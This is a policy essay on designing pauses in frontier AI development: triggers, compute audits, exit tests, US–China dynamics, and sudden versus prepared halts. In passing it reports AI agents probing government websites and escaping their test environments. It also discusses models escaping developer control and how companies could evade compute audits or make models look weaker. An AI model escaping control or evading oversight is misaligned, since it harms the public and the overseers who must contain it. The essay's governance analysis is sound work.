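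The speed limit requires a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. In the AI Futures Project's models, the speed limit delays the most dangerous capabilities by months rather than years.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the release, internal use or training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. Under such a procedure, the Commerce Department could hardly have sent Anthropic its June 2026 letter, which gave no explanation and no end date. Lifland supports the power to block but doubts that anyone can yet assess risks well enough to avoid contested decisions. He would rather cap the compute that companies use for capabilities research.

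Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and thinks compliance shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic was offering Congress something weaker.

### What should set off a halt

Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft bill in October. The bill would override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have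 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk.

Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Their objection is strong for training. Evaluators can seldom show that a risk is imminent before the model exists, and by then a spy could steal it. Scher and colleagues want to stop well before that point because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce dangerous abilities. They accept that this might mean giving up models that would have been harmless.

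Starting a pause when models reach a measured level of capability is a compromise between pausing immediately and waiting for an emergency. But publishing the threshold gives developers a reason to make a model look weaker than it is, and lets them roughly estimate how long they have before the pause.

An incident can also trigger a pause. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites. Within hours it stopped training its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This shows that a developer can stop quickly if it wants to. An incident is hard to dispute, but waiting for one means pausing only after something has gone wrong, and the first serious incident might do too much damage for anyone to learn from it.

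### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who finds a data centre still has to find out what it is computing. Larsen and Dean describe how companies could prove it:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with its owner, its code and data, and the chip-hours it used.
2. People and AI systems sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Work that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.
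3. Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the totals, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as something else.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

The random sample works well against large frauds. If 10% of the compute labelled as other work is really capabilities research, the chance that at least one of 30 samples comes from it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the share is 1%, the chance is about 26%. In both cases the auditor still has to notice that the description is false.

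Larsen and Dean admit that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company reporting 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%. Its progress would be about 16% faster than the rule intended, which is tolerable. Two of their biggest worries are that companies will rent chips that never appear in the log and mislabel research.

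Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every rule short of switching off the chips needs such audits, not only compute caps. For example, a company could break a waiting period by using chips that nobody was watching. Companies can start the audits voluntarily, before anyone agrees on a limit.

Audits of this kind depend on a legal system that can punish a company for lying. For agreements between rival governments, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that report what a chip is doing. They also propose searching for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence services and whistleblowers.

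### Who decides when it ends

Critics are mostly right to complain that pause proposals don't say what would end the pause or who would judge. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a safety field with years of successes, consensus that its methods work, and a globally monitored project to continue development. But they leave the details open, and "consensus" has the same weakness as the public satisfaction that India's environment minister demanded for aubergines. Jakub Pachocki's common limits would last until the ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone", but the passage Larsen and colleagues quote doesn't name it. The AI Futures Project's temporary stop would end once better rules were in place, which is the kind of condition that let the gain-of-function halts drag on.

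A company that judges its own safeguards can resume training too soon. OpenAI first stopped training in July, after the Hugging Face breach, and resumed after improving its test security. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that those improvements proved insufficient. In September the company said it would resume only when it was "confident" in additional safeguards, which again left the decision to OpenAI.

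A usable condition for ending the pause would specify a test and name an evaluator outside the companies to run it. For example, independent attackers might have 60 days to get a model out of its test environment, and training could resume if they failed. The rule should also say what happens if the evaluator never decides. Companies gain from delaying the test if the halt then ends automatically, but officials can extend the halt by doing nothing if it continues automatically. A rule that ends the halt by default, but lets the evaluator extend it three months at a time with published reasons, would at least make someone take responsibility for each extension.

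The choice of judge also matters because the companies have a stake in the answer. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies bending rules to their own advantage. Karpf (2026), writing from the other side of politics in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the AI race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

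The charge that a pause favours the leading companies fits some provisions better than others. Audits and licences cost a small company a larger share of its income. A percentage cap on research compute preserves existing leads, because a company with three times the chips may still do three times the research. But a waiting period mostly hurts the company with the best model. A rule can still be good if its sponsor profits from it, provided the sponsor doesn't administer it.

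Lifting the limits in stages after a halt can prevent a jump. Without stages, developers coming out of six months without growth could immediately make their largest training runs about 2.2 times as large (√5 ≈ 2.2). If the limit instead rose by 30% a month, they would need three months to reach that size and about six to catch up with the old trend, which would have kept rising. It would make sense to let training resume first, then internal use, then public release, with a test before each step.

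### Why China objects

The Chinese government has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", and the American proposals give it some grounds for saying so. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to learn from and fewer secrets to steal. To China, a pause on those terms could look like an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

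In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents. These measures resemble the first stage of the draft treaty. But Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and wanted to stay there.

Compensation could make a joint halt more attractive. The Montreal Protocol paid poorer countries to comply, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure. China would probably want chips. AI companies would need less compensation, since nearly all the proposals let them keep selling their existing products, but their suppliers might have a fair claim to some if orders stopped.

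### Matching provisions to failures

| Failure | Provision | Proposals that include it | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from suddenness | Existing models stay in use | Treaty; temporary stop; compute shares | Suppliers and investors bear the loss |
| Rush to beat the deadline | Little or no notice | Temporary stop | The treaty's staged start leaves time to race |
| Substitution | Limits on research or its compute | Treaty; compute shares | No sharp line between safety and capabilities |
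| Offshoring | Worldwide membership and export controls | Treaty; export controls in Amodei's plan | China and others may refuse |
| Concealment | Audits, chip tracking, embedded evaluators | All three sets, in different forms | Small or secret sites |
| Early reversal | Clear legal power and procedure | Amodei's principles | Companies can still lobby |
| Indefinite extension | Exit criteria and a judge | Treaty, as suggestions | No agreed test or independent judge |
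| Rebound | Limits that change in steps | Compute shares, adjusted to measured capability | No timetable |

### Six months in the United States, ordered overnight

Suppose that on 4 January the US government forbids American companies to run any training above 10²⁵ FLOP, anywhere in the world, until 4 July. It told nobody in advance and consulted no other country.

The suddenness of a training pause would do little harm, because developers could save their half-trained models within hours and customers would notice nothing. The government would struggle more, because it has no inspectors and would have to explain by the next morning whether the pause covers post-training. A company would sue, arguing that no law permits the order. If the government expected to lose, it might settle for promises within weeks, as it did with Anthropic in June.

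If final training runs use about 10% of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, pausing them leaves the other 90% in use, and developers start moving the freed chips to that research the same day. By Tadepalli's formula, this speeds up the remaining research by about 5%, since (10 ÷ 9)^0.45 ≈ 1.05. By July, better algorithms may more than double what a given run can achieve.

Few American companies can move abroad, because the order still applies to them there and they can't build a frontier site in six months. Foreign competition is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, so the American lead might be gone at about the time the halt ends. The lead would probably shrink by less than six months, because American research would continue and Chinese developers would have no newer American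 models to copy.

Nobody has set up audits, so a company could hide a large training run by calling it an experiment or splitting it into parts below the limit. But few executives would risk exposure by a whistleblower and prosecution just to avoid a six-month delay.

In July all developers restart at once and make up most of the delay, as they would after a one-year cap. Capabilities due in 2027 arrive up to six months late. Those due in 2028 are barely delayed, except to the extent that researchers lacked the help of newer models. The order achieves little unless the companies used the time to improve security and alignment, which it did not require.

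### The same halt after preparation

Now suppose the government first prepares for six months. Congress gives an agency the power to order a halt, companies begin logging their compute, and auditors practise on real data. The law specifies which tests will end the halt and who will run them. It sets no start date for the halt, but until the halt begins, no company may do a training run larger than today's largest.

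The temporary limit on run size matters because developers could complete a frontier run during the six months of preparation. The limit stops them from competing to do bigger runs, though they can still hurry to finish runs of the permitted size.

The prepared halt can also cover research. With a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, progress runs at about half speed, and six months of better algorithms give a gain of about 1.6 times instead of 2.4. Companies move staff and chips to safety research, and the limits rise in steps after July. A court challenge is likely to fail, so companies have less hope of an early reversal.

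China would still be outside the pause, so preparation does not remove the threat to the American lead. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. If the two companies were equally capable, the American one could therefore cut its research compute by about 70% and still keep pace.

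A large advantage in chips supports a cap rather than a complete halt, because developers can't benefit from the advantage if they may not use the chips for research. The argument also assumes that export controls keep working and that China can't pool its companies' chips more effectively than the United States can. Parrack adds that OpenAI has already lost weeks to months through failed runs and forced pauses, so a slower, steadier pace might set developers back less than it seems. Better security would also help keep spies from eroding the lead.

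### If China joins

When both countries halt, neither has to fear that the other will overtake it openly. Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer is a couple of years behind, so other countries matter little over six months. The main danger then is that either government could secretly break its promise to halt.

A six-month pause would be long enough for someone to cheat, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. Based on the ratio of power to chips at the New Carlisle site, the cluster would draw about 31 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. Smugglers have already brought many times 20,000 chips into China, and the owners of those chips would be reluctant to register them. Inspectors would therefore have to locate most of the chips before the pause began, which could take longer than the pause itself.

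A cheat would gain little from a single run of that size, however, because the resulting model would be roughly as good as those already on sale. Both governments might accept imperfect inspection for six months, but they could not accept it for several years, because the cheat could use each secret model to build a better one.

A country could also halt alone and invite others to follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes how a single company could do this. It would stop capabilities research, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else stopped. It could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, without waiting for a common definition. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its example was working. A government would face the same problem. If Chinese developers released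 nothing for three months, they might have stopped, or they might be training a large model.

### Provisions that conflict

Advance notice of a pause helps officials write a better rule, but it also gives developers time to race ahead before the pause begins. Passing a law without a starting date can reduce this conflict, but only if the pause takes effect as soon as the government announces it.

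The scope of a pause is harder to choose, because a narrow halt leaves most research untouched and a wide one causes constant arguments over borderline projects. The treaty has the widest scope and would have governments question scientists about their ideas. A narrow halt may be enough for six months, because algorithmic improvements would have little time to accumulate, but a halt of several years would need to be wide.

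Openness can also undermine security. Publishing safety research stops companies from disguising other work as safety research, but some of it would help foreign developers or attackers. Inspectors with full access could steal what they see. An exact test for ending the pause protects companies from an endless halt, but they could train a model to pass it without making the model safer. Amodei's defined procedure would prevent arbitrary orders, but training would continue during each hearing and appeal.

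These conflicts are a reason to work out the details in advance. Leicht expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, perhaps after another incident, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

### When a fast stop is still better

Waiting to prepare also carries a risk, which depends on how dangerous the intervening months are. Suppose that a successful halt lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 4 percentage points and a failed one raises it by 1. If an overnight halt has a 60% chance of failure, its expected benefit is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 point. If preparation reduces the chance of failure to 30%, the expected benefit rises to 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5 points. Six months of preparation is then worthwhile unless an overnight halt would avert more than 1.5 points of risk during those months, or 0.25 points a month.

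That figure may be high in ordinary times, but it would be low if a model had just escaped its developer's control, if AI systems had begun to build their successors with little supervision, or if thieves were about to steal a dangerous model. In any of these cases, advance notice would help developers finish what the halt was meant to prevent. KatjaGrace goes further and argues that the stakes of too much regulation are minuscule next to those of too little. That argument is convincing if the worst result of a bad rule is delay, but less so if the rule might give the lead to a more reckless developer.

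A fast stop is also more attractive when it is narrow and easy to reverse, such as a month-long halt to one company's training runs. The government doesn't need a treaty to impose that, and China could gain only a few weeks.

Governments could also pause first and prepare during the pause, as the AI Futures Project suggests. This removes the risk of waiting, but the American suspension of gain-of-function research in 2025 started the same way and was meant to last only four months. An emergency order should therefore expire after a few weeks unless a named official who doesn't work for a developer publishes a reason to extend it.
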